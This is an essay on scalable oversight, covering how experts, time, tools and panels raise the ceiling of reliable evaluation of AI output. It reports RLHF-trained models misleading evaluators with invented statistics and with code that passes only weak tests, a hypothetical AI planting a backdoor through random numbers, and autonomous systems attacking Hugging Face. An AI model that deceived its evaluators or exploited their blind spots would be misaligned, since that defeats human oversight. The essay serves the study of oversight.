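# How far AI-assisted expert panels push the ceiling of reliable evaluation

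## Judging a system that knows more than its judge

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems that are better than they are at a task. People rate a model's answers during training and test the finished model before others rely on it. Both uses of human judgment assume that the judge can tell right output from wrong, but beyond some level of difficulty she no longer can. Researchers have tried to measure that level and raise it.

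A clear case came from mathematics in May 2026. Paul Erdős had conjectured that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart cannot grow much faster than n (formally, at most n^(1+o(1)), where the o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows). *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) recounts that combinatorialists believed him for eighty years, until an internal OpenAI model produced a counterexample using algebraic number theory, a subject that mathematicians had developed for other purposes. A combinatorialist who expected the opposite answer, and who probably could not have found the proof herself, may still be able to judge it. Nine mathematicians judged this one, and *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gave a version simpler and somewhat more general than the model's.

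### Why checking can be easier than producing, and when it is not

A proof gives the reasons for its conclusion, so a reader can check it without repeating the search that produced it. The model had to search among constructions that mostly lead nowhere to find this proof, but the combinatorialist only has to check that each step is valid. Computer science makes this difference precise with the class NP, which contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that many of these problems can't be solved quickly.

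Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, extends the principle from formal problems to sport, consumer products, employment and research. His most concrete figures concern NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes more than 1,000 hours by his estimate, and four reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. Chance could explain much of this agreement. If committees accept one paper in four, two that chose at random would agree on 62.5% of papers (0.25² + 0.75²). Agreement also doesn't establish correctness, since two committees can overlook the same flaw.

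The appeal to NP is also limited because NP is by definition the set of problems with easily checked solutions, so the theory gives no reason to expect any particular real task to belong there. Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do, about equally hard, and harder to check. A sudoku takes far longer to solve than to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Proposing a new diet takes a second, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years. An answer key makes a hard check trivial, but someone has to produce the key first.

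Leike names exceptions, where checking work is no easier than producing it. You can write your own signature more easily than anyone else can authenticate it. A system that wants to deceive its judge can also choose flaws that are hard to see. In his hypothetical example, a malicious AI writes training code and plants a backdoor in the resulting model just by controlling the random numbers. A reviewer who has never heard of the trick will pass the code. If she thinks it unsafe to run the code before reviewing it, Leike suspects that she might do better to rewrite it from scratch than to look for the flaw.

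Hopes for assisted judging often rest on the idea that checking whether a possible bug is real is much easier than finding it, as Leike argues in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) applies the same idea to proofs. But a proof is right only if every step is, so a judge can confirm a dozen errors, see each one repaired, and still not know whether another remains. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), which examines the reviews of ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026, therefore uses a separate verdict, "verification incomplete", for checking too shallow to support a judgement either way.

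Liu and two co-authors had an AI-assisted draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory question open for over 55 years. Liu reports that twelve rounds of checks by leading AI models found nothing wrong with it. OSVerify, a system in which one AI agent proposes possible errors and a second tests each one, then found a mistake that affected three places. If each of the twelve rounds had independently had an even chance of catching the mistake, all twelve would have missed it about once in 4,000 tries. So either the mistake was very hard for those models to detect, or the rounds tended to miss the same errors.

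Surface quality used to help the judge. Experienced mathematicians get an early impression of a human argument from what *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) calls its "smell", because an author without good intuition usually makes superficial slips as well as deep ones. Language models rarely make the superficial slips. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, a paper can therefore read well and contain a fundamental flaw that takes an expert a long time to find. The flaw can be as small as a sign error, which led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts in October 2026, a day after publishing them (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026).

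### The ceiling and the gap

The *ceiling of reliable evaluation* is the hardest level of task at which an evaluator can still tell right output from wrong well enough for the verdict's purpose. The *capability gap* is how much better the evaluated system is at the task than its unaided evaluators. These are separate quantities, and a wide gap does not always put a task above the ceiling. The nine mathematicians who checked the unit distance proof could evaluate it reliably despite a wide gap. People who check signatures easily fail even though there is hardly any gap, since everybody can sign their own name.

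The phrase "well enough for their purpose" makes the ceiling depend on the stakes. A judge who catches half the errors may be good enough to sort a reading list but not to approve a drug dose.

To locate the ceiling, a researcher needs *ground truth*, the correct verdict established independently of the evaluation being tested. A judge can fail in two ways. *False acceptance* means passing output that is wrong. OpenAI's internal review passed eleven preprints in which, according to Liu, OSVerify found mistakes that experts then confirmed (the main conclusions survived revision). The other failure is rejecting output that is right. One early objection in the record that Sienicki and Sienicki examined was mathematically sound but applied to a formula that was not in the manuscript. Software extracting text from a PDF had dropped an overbar, which turned a probability of failure into a probability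 of success.

The last is the *deference baseline*, the accuracy an evaluator gets by accepting whatever the AI says. It equals the AI's own accuracy, so it varies widely with the material. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) assembled 16 AI-written research proofs, each refereed by two or three mathematicians. Thirteen were flawed. An evaluator who accepted every proof would be right on 3 of the 16, or 19%, while one who rejected every proof unread would score 81%.

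### Three questions and two judges

A single accuracy figure can look like an answer to three different questions.

- Does the help improve the human? The comparison is between her score with help and her score without it.
- Does the human with the AI beat the AI alone? Here the comparison is with the deference baseline. A team that beats both the AI alone and the human alone shows *complementarity*.
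- Do her verdicts catch the AI's errors? Answering this takes a separate count of the wrong answers she rejected and of the right answers she rejected along with them.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. Judge A accepts every answer. Judge B rejects 60 of the 100 wrong answers, but also 90 of the 900 right ones.

| | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Errors accepted | Errors rejected | Accuracy of verdicts | Errors among accepted answers |
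|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 900 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| Judge B | 810 | 90 | 40 | 60 | 87% | 4.7% |

Judge A is more accurate than Judge B but has done nothing. Judge B scores three points below the deference baseline, yet anyone who relies on the answers she passed meets fewer than half as many errors. This improvement comes from telling right answers from wrong ones, not just from rejecting many answers. A judge who rejected 150 answers at random would throw out about 15 errors and 135 right answers, leaving the error rate at 10%.

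Let p be the share of the model's answers that are right, s the share of its errors that the judge rejects, and f the share of its right answers that she rejects. Her accuracy is p(1 − f) + (1 − p)s, which exceeds the deference baseline, p, only if s/f is greater than p/(1 − p). If the model is right nine times in ten, she must be more than nine times as likely to reject an error as to reject a right answer, and Judge B is only six times as likely. But whenever s is greater than f, the answers she accepts contain a smaller share of errors than the model's raw output. A judge whose s/f is between 1 and p/(1 − p) is therefore less accurate than the baseline but still filters out errors.

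Better models widen that range. If the model were right 99% of the time and Judge B kept the same two rates, her accuracy would be 89.7%, more than nine points below the baseline. She would still reduce the error rate from 1% of all answers to about 0.45% of the answers she accepted.

Judge B prevents 60 false acceptances but wrongly rejects 90 answers, so, leaving her salary aside, she is worth using if a false acceptance is more than one and a half times as harmful as a wrongful rejection. If somebody who can settle her 150 rejected answers correctly reviews them, 960 of the 1,000 final answers are right. Some users could not use her at all. Liu requires a verifier to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while wrongly rejecting no more than a small fixed share of valid ones. If that share is 5%, Judge B rejects too many valid answers to qualify. A deliberately weak language model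 that simply gave its verdict on 108 solutions to problems from the Putnam mathematics competition also failed, because it could stay within the limit only by accepting every solution, as Judge A does.

The confusion also runs the other way, because a team can be more accurate than either member without catching any errors on the questions the judge can't answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a strategy that does this: the judge answers the questions she knows and defers to the model on the rest. Suppose there are 100 two-option questions. The judge knows 40 of the answers and would have to guess at the other 60, so she would get about 70 right alone. The model is 75% accurate on both groups. Together they get 40 + 45 = 85 right, which is complementarity because it beats either alone. But she accepts all 15 of the model's errors on the 60 questions she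 can't answer, so the strategy does not raise the ceiling on what she can reliably evaluate.

Accuracy alone, then, does not measure oversight. A study has to report how often judges reject wrong output and how often they reject right output, both for tasks they could not have done unaided.

### Sandwiching

Those counts need ground truth, which nobody has for output above every judge's ceiling. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed a way to practise for this situation, called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then look for a method by which the less capable group can reproduce the more capable group's judgements. The less capable group cannot judge the task unaided, but the more capable group can, so it can score the result. In Cotra's examples, people who cannot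 program supervise a coding model, people who know very little physics supervise a model that answers physics questions, and people who barely know French supervise a translation model.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a protocol with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts try to get reliable performance out of the model without any help from experts, including anything experts have already written. Experts examine the result only after the non-experts are convinced that they have succeeded. In the outer loop, researchers repeat the exercise with new methods until they have one that works at the first attempt, with no expert correction. Anyone supervising a system that outperforms every expert will need a method that works under these conditions.

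Their own trial, in which people chatting with an unreliable model outscored both the model and their unaided selves, relaxed the protocol. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which is probably the most serious concession because they never faced the hard part, judging without ground truth when a method is good enough to trust. The trial also showed how small the capability gap between participants and the model can be. The researchers left out two of their ten participants, who had scored 84% and 89% unaided where the others averaged 57% and 49%, because both had beaten the model and left no gap to study.

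A sandwiching experiment needs experts who can check the results. Bowman and colleagues treat the experts' evaluation as an upper bound on the quality of supervision available, so the design can test a method only below the level that the best experts already reach. A panel of combinatorialists scoring answers to Erdős's question in April 2026 would probably have marked the correct answer wrong.

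Cotra replies that a method that has worked in several subjects, and for people at several levels of skill, has no particular reason to stop working when models go from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. That seems fair for a small step, but it is still an extrapolation, and if it fails, nobody will be in a position to notice. Cotra suggests that researchers could give assistance to both novices and experts and check whether the novices still match the experts, or they could wait and compare verdicts with events, as with forecasts of share prices. In the first check, however, the two groups may agree because they rely on the same assistant and have absorbed the same mistakes.

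More time, more experts, better tools and AI assistants might each raise the ceiling itself. More time lets a judge check steps she would otherwise take on trust, but time is scarce. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on one day in October 2026, and Infobae reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard had reviewed thirty of them, all in his own specialty. More experts bring knowledge that no single reader has, such as the number theory a combinatorialist would need for the unit distance proof. Better tools, from search engines to formal verification, in which a small, fixed program accepts only valid logical steps, take over part of the checking. AI assistants can point the judge to the passages most likely to be wrong, but she then has to decide how far to believe the assistant, which may also know more than she does.

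## What more time and search tools add

More time helps a judge only with errors she can find. She can catch a false citation by looking it up and an arithmetic slip by redoing the sum. Finding other errors takes knowledge or an idea that she lacks, which is why the reviewer in Leike's backdoor example could read the code all week and still approve it.

### A simple model of checking

Suppose that a judge can never find a share u of the errors, and that she finds each of the others at a constant rate of k per hour. The chance that a findable error survives t hours of checking is then e^(−kt), so the share of all errors that she has found by time t is

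(1 − u)(1 − e^(−kt)).

The numbers below are invented. The first column uses u = 0.3 and k = 0.5. The second doubles her speed, and the third keeps her original speed but cuts the share she can never find to a tenth.

| Hours of checking | u = 0.3, k = 0.5 | u = 0.3, k = 1 | u = 0.1, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 44% | 35% |
| 4 | 61% | 69% | 78% |
| 16 | 70% | 70% | 90% |

In the first column, the judge finds 28% of the errors in the first hour, about 6% in the fourth and almost none in the sixteenth. Working faster helps if she is short of time, but it doesn't change how many errors she has found after sixteen hours. Only a lower u would increase that number.

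The value of u depends on the judge and her tools as well as on the task. Training lowers it, and so does a colleague who knows the subject she doesn't. A search engine raises k when it speeds up a check she could have done anyway, and lowers u when she can use it to find and understand a fact she lacked. It helps less when she doesn't know what to look for, and online research can make people more confident in wrong answers. Given months, she could learn the subject herself, so u is constant only over shorter periods. The value of u can also rise if developers train a system in a way that favours the errors judges miss.

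Real errors vary in how hard they are to find, so it is difficult to tell errors the judge would never find from those she would find slowly. If she could find the 30% counted as unfindable at a rate of 0.01 per hour, the ones she found would make up only 0.3% of all errors after one hour and 4.4% after sixteen. The model also leaves out the right answers she rejects, and she may reject more of them when she searches longer for faults.

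### Half an hour with the web

In 2023 Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of difficult science questions designed to be "Google-proof", meaning that a web search would not give away the answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as 448 four-option multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists who held or were working towards a PhD in the same field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, although they had unrestricted access to the web and spent an average of over 30 minutes on each question.

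Someone guessing at random would score 25%. If people either know an answer or pick at random, the outsiders' 34% means they knew about 12% of the answers, and the specialists' 65% means they knew about 53%. So half an hour and a search engine did little to make up for the outsiders' lack of training in the subject.

The result is weaker evidence about the effect of time than it seems. The outsiders weren't tested with much less or much more time, such as five minutes or five hours, so their scores don't show whether they had stopped making progress. The questions were also designed to be hard to answer by searching, unlike most things that people need to check. And the outsiders had to produce an answer, which can be harder than judging one.

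AI models have since overtaken both groups. Most published scores use GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 questions that the specialists answered correctly and that at most one in three outsiders got right. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* puts the best model at 95.45% as of September 2026, which is nine wrong answers. Vals AI no longer tests new models on the benchmark because their scores are too close to tell them apart. The deference baseline is therefore 95%, and a judge who looks for the nine errors beats it only if she is more than 21 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one.

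### Minutes against a model trained for approval

Nobody was trying to persuade the outsiders who took GPQA, but developers often train models on human approval, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this training affects people who have only a few minutes to judge the model's output.

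Wen and colleagues hired evaluators for two tasks. In the first, 35 experienced readers saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a question with two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, 10 students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Each group judged output from a small model before and after RLHF, on 250 questions, without knowing which version had produced it. The researchers checked the reading verdicts against answers from people who had no time limit, and the programming verdicts against an average of 34 tests per problem.

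They trained the reading model in two ways, once on ratings of similar arguments and once on general preferences between chatbots.

| | False acceptance before | False acceptance after | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
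| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models hardly improved at either task, yet evaluators approved their output 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the rise. Laziness can't explain it either, because readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds against 540).

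In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two options, which is worse than chance. The simple model can't explain this, because in it a judge either finds an error or misses it. These evaluators read arguments with invented statistics and selective quotation, which moved them towards the wrong answer.

More time would probably have helped the readers. The passage takes about fifteen minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so they could not finish it in the three minutes they had. The people who supplied the correct answers had no time limit, though they also had no misleading argument in front of them. The programmers seem to have had a different problem. In a pilot they had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, the model's wrong programs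 could pass every test the evaluators wrote, and one of these programs passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. Ten more minutes of writing simple tests would have added little, but testing large or awkward inputs in that time might have exposed the fault.

The time limit was the same throughout, so the figures can't distinguish errors that take longer to find from errors that evaluators would never find. If every rejected program counts as an error found, the programmers caught 70.4% of wrong programs before the model's training and 52.1% after it. Two explanations fit these figures exactly. The training may only have slowed the programmers down, so that they could eventually have found every error. In that case, they would have caught 90% of the trained model's errors with half an hour per program. Or they may have worked at the same speed as before, but the training made about 27%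 of the errors impossible for them to find. In that case, they would never have caught more than 73%.

Measuring at two times would tell them apart. If judges find a share a of the errors in t hours and a share b in 2t hours, the model gives

u = 1 − a²/(2a − b).

If judges find 44.2% of the errors in two hours and 60.5% in four, u is 0.30. But if the four-hour figure were 65%, u would be only 0.17, so the experiment needs many errors or much longer sessions to give a useful estimate. It should also include correct output, to measure how many right answers the judges reject as they spend more time.

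Giving raters more time during training may not prevent the problem either. The people who rated similar arguments had no time limit, yet false acceptance rose as much with their ratings as with the chatbot preferences. The second model, which only imitates the raters, may have contributed to that increase. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models misled people far less often.

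### Hours as a budget

Most evaluators, like referees in mathematics, have a fixed number of hours and a growing pile of work, so they can't choose to spend sixteen hours on one piece. A judge can therefore run out of time well before the work becomes too difficult for her. With u = 0.3 and k = 0.5, a judge whose pile doubles, cutting her time per item from four hours to two, finds 44% of the errors instead of 61%. At ten minutes per item she finds under 6%, and each further doubling of the pile nearly halves that share. Removing every gap in her knowledge would raise it only to 8%, while a full hour per item would raise it to 28%.

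Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output in AI research to overwhelm human oversight long before experts become unable to understand it. Their evidence comes from 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when their methods detected no AI-written changes, with the nine months to June 2026, and found that the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the later period.

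Excluding accounts that submit changes in bulk, people other than the author still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. But reviewers left fewer comments, down from 3.96 per thousand lines of code in early 2024 to 1.82 by June 2026 on changes with no sign of AI use and 1.44 on changes with one.

Most of the first fall comes from longer changes. Bodkin and colleagues' published counts imply that the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while comments per change fell only from 1.45 to 1.10. Changes with detected AI use averaged about 770 lines and 1.11 comments. Reviewers seem to give long and short changes similar amounts of attention.

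The number of comments doesn't directly measure how many errors reviewers found, though. Cleaner code needs fewer comments, other AI systems may have caught mistakes before a human looked, and the line counts include automatically generated files that nobody would read closely. Growth in the number of projects doesn't explain the decline, which also appears among 332 repositories that were active throughout. The share of the bulk accounts' changes that people reviewed fell more clearly, from about half in early 2024 to 20% in June 2026, although it was still 44% in the repositories active throughout.

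Bodkin and colleagues propose using scarce hours to examine a sample of the work and the staff responsible for it. In a *comprehension audit*, independent auditors choose and study a piece of research, then call its producers to a meeting at short notice. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last ninety minutes. The staff explain the design, the code's behaviour, their process and their findings, without using AI to analyse the work or compose answers. At least one of them must answer adequately on each important aspect, but nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers don't know. If the staff fail, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until they have fixed the gap in their understanding.

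If a share r of projects would fail an audit, n random audits include at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − r)^n. A 99% chance of finding a failure therefore takes 17 audits if a quarter of projects would fail, and 90 if 5% would. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or about 45 hours each. Because each audit takes so long, random audits can show that a company has widely lost track of its own work, but they are a poor way to find one bad project among hundreds.

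An audit checks whether anyone understood the work well enough for their approval to count. A pass doesn't mean that the work is correct, because the rules are designed not to fail a team for an error of scientific judgement that it can explain. No company has yet tried such an audit.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders who examine AI companies have even less time than the staff. In July 2026, autonomous systems belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, and one from another non-profit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they first had two days on site and eventually six. Because they had so much material and so little time, they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, the kind of system they were investigating.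 They described the agents as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Two companies have since let evaluators in for longer. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. CNA reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Under these terms, Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what METR publishes but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may dispute a redaction in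 public.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will monitor training runs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest commitment with a stated length, in which six people spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether anyone would notice. If all six work full time, that is 24 person-months, compared with at most 18 person-days on site for the Hugging Face investigation.

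Staff time raises t, but access affects u. Even with more months, assessors won't find a problem whose only trace is in a message they can't open. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. She thinks interviews matter because employees tell outsiders what the outsiders are missing. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such arrangements exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

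In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The article also quotes Apollo's terms, which let it publish what its team learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

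## What a panel of experts adds

An error that one judge would never find may be obvious to a colleague. Several specialists in the same subject can each judge the whole output and pool their verdicts, as three radiologists might read one scan. This suits questions that every member can judge but sometimes gets wrong. When nobody on the panel can judge a question alone, specialists in different subjects can divide the output, so that each judges only the part she understands.

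### Pooling verdicts

The mathematics of pooling goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published a theorem about juries in 1785. Its premises are strict. The question has two possible answers, and every judge has the same chance p, above one half, of picking the correct one. The judges also err independently, so one judge's mistake doesn't make another's any more likely. Under these conditions a majority is right more often than a single judge, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the panel grows. For an odd number n of judges, that chance is the sum of

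C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k)

over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n.

If nine judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But if they are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 27% of the time, and a larger panel would do worse. A panel amplifies its members' shared mistakes as well as their competence. Before May 2026, adding more combinatorialists to a vote on Erdős's question would only have made the wrong answer more likely to win.

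The readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment were right about one of the trained models only 41.5% of the time. If every reader had that same chance of being right on every question, a majority of nine independent readers would be right about 30% of the time.

An average accuracy above one half doesn't make pooling safe either, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest, for an average of 70%. A majority of nine judges would be right on 98% of the easier questions but only 27% of the harder ones, or 80% overall. If the judges were 70% accurate on every question, the majority would be right 90% of the time. A very large panel would score about 75%, since it would get nearly every easier question right and nearly every harder one wrong. Pooling can therefore raise the ceiling of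 reliable evaluation only on questions where individual judges do better than chance.

The voting rule matters too. The table compares voting rules for a panel of three judges like Judge B in the earlier example, assuming that they err independently and that the model they are judging is right 90% of the time.

| Rule | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Accuracy of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
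| One judge decides | 60% | 10% | 87% |
| Two of three must object | 65% | 3% | 94% |
| One objection is enough | 94% | 27% | 75% |

A majority vote of the panel beats the 90% deference baseline, mostly because it rejects fewer correct answers than a single judge does. It catches barely more errors. If any one member can reject an answer, the panel catches nearly all the errors but also rejects more than a quarter of the correct answers.

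Judges who can explain their objections may escape this trade-off. If one referee finds a false step in a proof that the other two missed, their oversight no longer matters as long as they can confirm the error. They can also dismiss an objection that rests on a misreading. A simple vote ignores these explanations and counts a referee who found a fatal mistake the same as one who missed it.

### When judges make the same mistakes

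Specialists in a subject have read the same textbooks, and a persuasive passage can mislead all of them at once. The error correlation r measures how strongly they tend to err on the same items. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err together.

Consider the share of a panel that is wrong on an item. If each judge's error has variance v, and every pair of judges has the same correlation r, the variance of that share is

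(v/n)(1 + (n − 1)r).

If each judge's error has variance v and any two judges' errors have correlation r, the average of n judges' scores has error variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m independent judges it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r), the number of independent judges that the panel is worth. Nine judges with r = 0.3 are worth 9/3.4, or about 2.6, independent judges. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so with this correlation no panel of any size is worth more than about 3.3 independent judges.

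The formula describes the spread of the average verdict, so it is only a rough guide to how often a majority is right. A majority of three independent judges, each right 70% of the time, is right 78% of the time. For the nine correlated judges, the figure is about 76% under the beta-binomial, a standard model in which the chance of being right varies from item to item. That is much closer to the 70% of one judge than to the 90% of nine independent ones. A panel may therefore gain more from someone with a different background, even someone slightly less accurate, than from another member of the same school.

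How often two judges agree doesn't determine r, the correlation between their errors. Two judges who agree on about seven items in ten might each be right 82% of the time with independent errors, or 70% of the time with r = 0.3. Distinguishing these cases requires testing the judges on items with known answers.

The correlation is probably highest when people review their own work. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), AI agents that reviewed their own mathematical claims rejected 3 of 831. A fresh AI reviewer then rejected 20 of 206 claims that the agents had accepted. The 206 weren't a random sample, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large.

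### Dividing a question that nobody can answer alone

A cardiologist who doesn't know what is wrong with a patient may still be able to tell that the heart isn't the cause. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such rulings, without needing anyone who can answer the questions.

The method needs multiple-choice questions with K options and one specialist for each option. For each question, an organiser picks a specialist at random and asks whether her option is correct. The organiser learns the correct answer if she says yes, but only rules out her option if she says no.

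Take the questions on which the specialist said no. Let A be the model's accuracy and m the share of these questions on which the model chose the very option that she ruled out. The model can do that only when it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − A. It has then chosen one of K − 1 wrong options, and she is equally likely to have ruled out any of them. So m = (1 − A)/(K − 1), which rearranges to

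A = 1 − (K − 1)m.

With five options and m = 0.06, the model's accuracy is 1 − 4 × 0.06, or 76%.

The derivation assumes that the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. Picking specialists at random guarantees this, provided that they never make mistakes. A hospital would normally choose the specialist based on symptoms, sending a patient with chest pain to the cardiologist. If the model's wrong answers tend to be diagnoses that the person at the front desk also suspects, specialists will rule them out more often than the derivation assumes. If that happened twice as often as assumed, m would be 0.12 and the estimate would fall to 52%, although the model would be as accurate as before. Specialists' mistakes can also distort the estimate, because the formula multiplies any error in m by K − 1.

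A ruling also carries less information than a correct answer, so an evaluator needs (1 + (K − 2)/A)n rulings to match the precision of n correct answers. That is about five times as many in the example above, and 71 times as many for a model that is right 20% of the time on questions with 16 options.

Yin and colleagues simulated the specialists by taking benchmarks with answer keys and generating the rulings that perfect specialists would have given. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects, the average estimate of a small OpenAI model's accuracy was 77.0% across three runs with 300 rulings each, while the full answer key gave 78.0%. But the estimates had a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for runs with 300 correct answers. Combining the two kinds of label, with more weight on the more precise estimate, brought the average to 78.0% and the standard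 deviation down to 1.6.

The method did worst on 496 Japanese financial reports, where the model had to name each company's industry from 16 options. The model's accuracy was estimated at 10.8% from rulings alone, but was 19.4% when measured against the correct answers. Yin and colleagues also used estimates from rulings to choose between designs for AI agents, and the chosen designs beat hand-made ones on three benchmarks. These results test the arithmetic, but we still don't know how accurate real specialists would be.

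The estimate also doesn't identify which answers are wrong. In the example with five options, 24 of every 100 answers are wrong, and the specialists' rulings expose six of them. If specialists can reliably confirm their own option as well as rule it out, someone evaluating a single model would do better to send each answer to the specialist for the option the model chose. That specialist could then say directly whether the answer is right. But an evaluator can reuse random rulings for any number of models, which is useful when comparing hundreds of agent designs.

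Dividing the work creates another problem that better sampling can't fix. Yin and colleagues suggest applying the method to software debugging, where each engineer would rule out her own component. But some bugs come from the way two components fit together. Each engineer can then truthfully report that her part works as designed, and the real cause isn't on the list of options.

The same thing can happen with a proof that applies a theorem from one subject to an object from another. One specialist confirms that the theorem is true and another confirms that the object exists, but neither checks that the object meets the theorem's conditions. When a panel divides the work by subject, someone who knows something about both subjects has to be responsible for checking how the parts fit together.

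### First Proof begins without referees

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) shows how panels handle real AI output. In February 2026, these research mathematicians published ten questions that had come up in their own research, for anyone to try with an AI system. They had solved each one, usually in five pages or less, but had kept the answers off the internet. They set no formal grading scheme and noted that a question can have several correct proofs, so an expert has to assess each attempt.

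The experts soon found that some of the models' attempts were nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* explains that the models overstated the real results they cited and buried crucial mistakes deep in tedious calculations.

Informal consultation with experts didn't settle whether OpenAI's proofs were correct. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that OpenAI, after hearing from experts, thought six of its proofs were very likely correct, but mathematicians then found possible holes in at least one of them. For some problems, OpenAI had also used human judgment to pick the best of several attempts. That can make checking harder, because a flawed proof is more likely to be picked if its flaw is easy to overlook.

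### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 referees, three for each of ten new problems. The panel divided the work by subject, and the specialists in each subject pooled their verdicts (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026).

Four systems produced 39 solutions, because an error on OpenAI's servers cost one system an answer. The organisers gave the solutions random animal names and assigned each to two or three referees, who met at Harvard for two days. Referees could ask one another to clarify the mathematics but had to reach their own verdicts, which the editors then combined. They chose from four grades:

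- essentially flawless, if any remaining complaint was about style;
- minor revisions, if the solution had a few errors that were easy to correct;
- major revisions, if repairing a flaw would take significant work;
- reject, if the strategy wasn't clearly salvageable.

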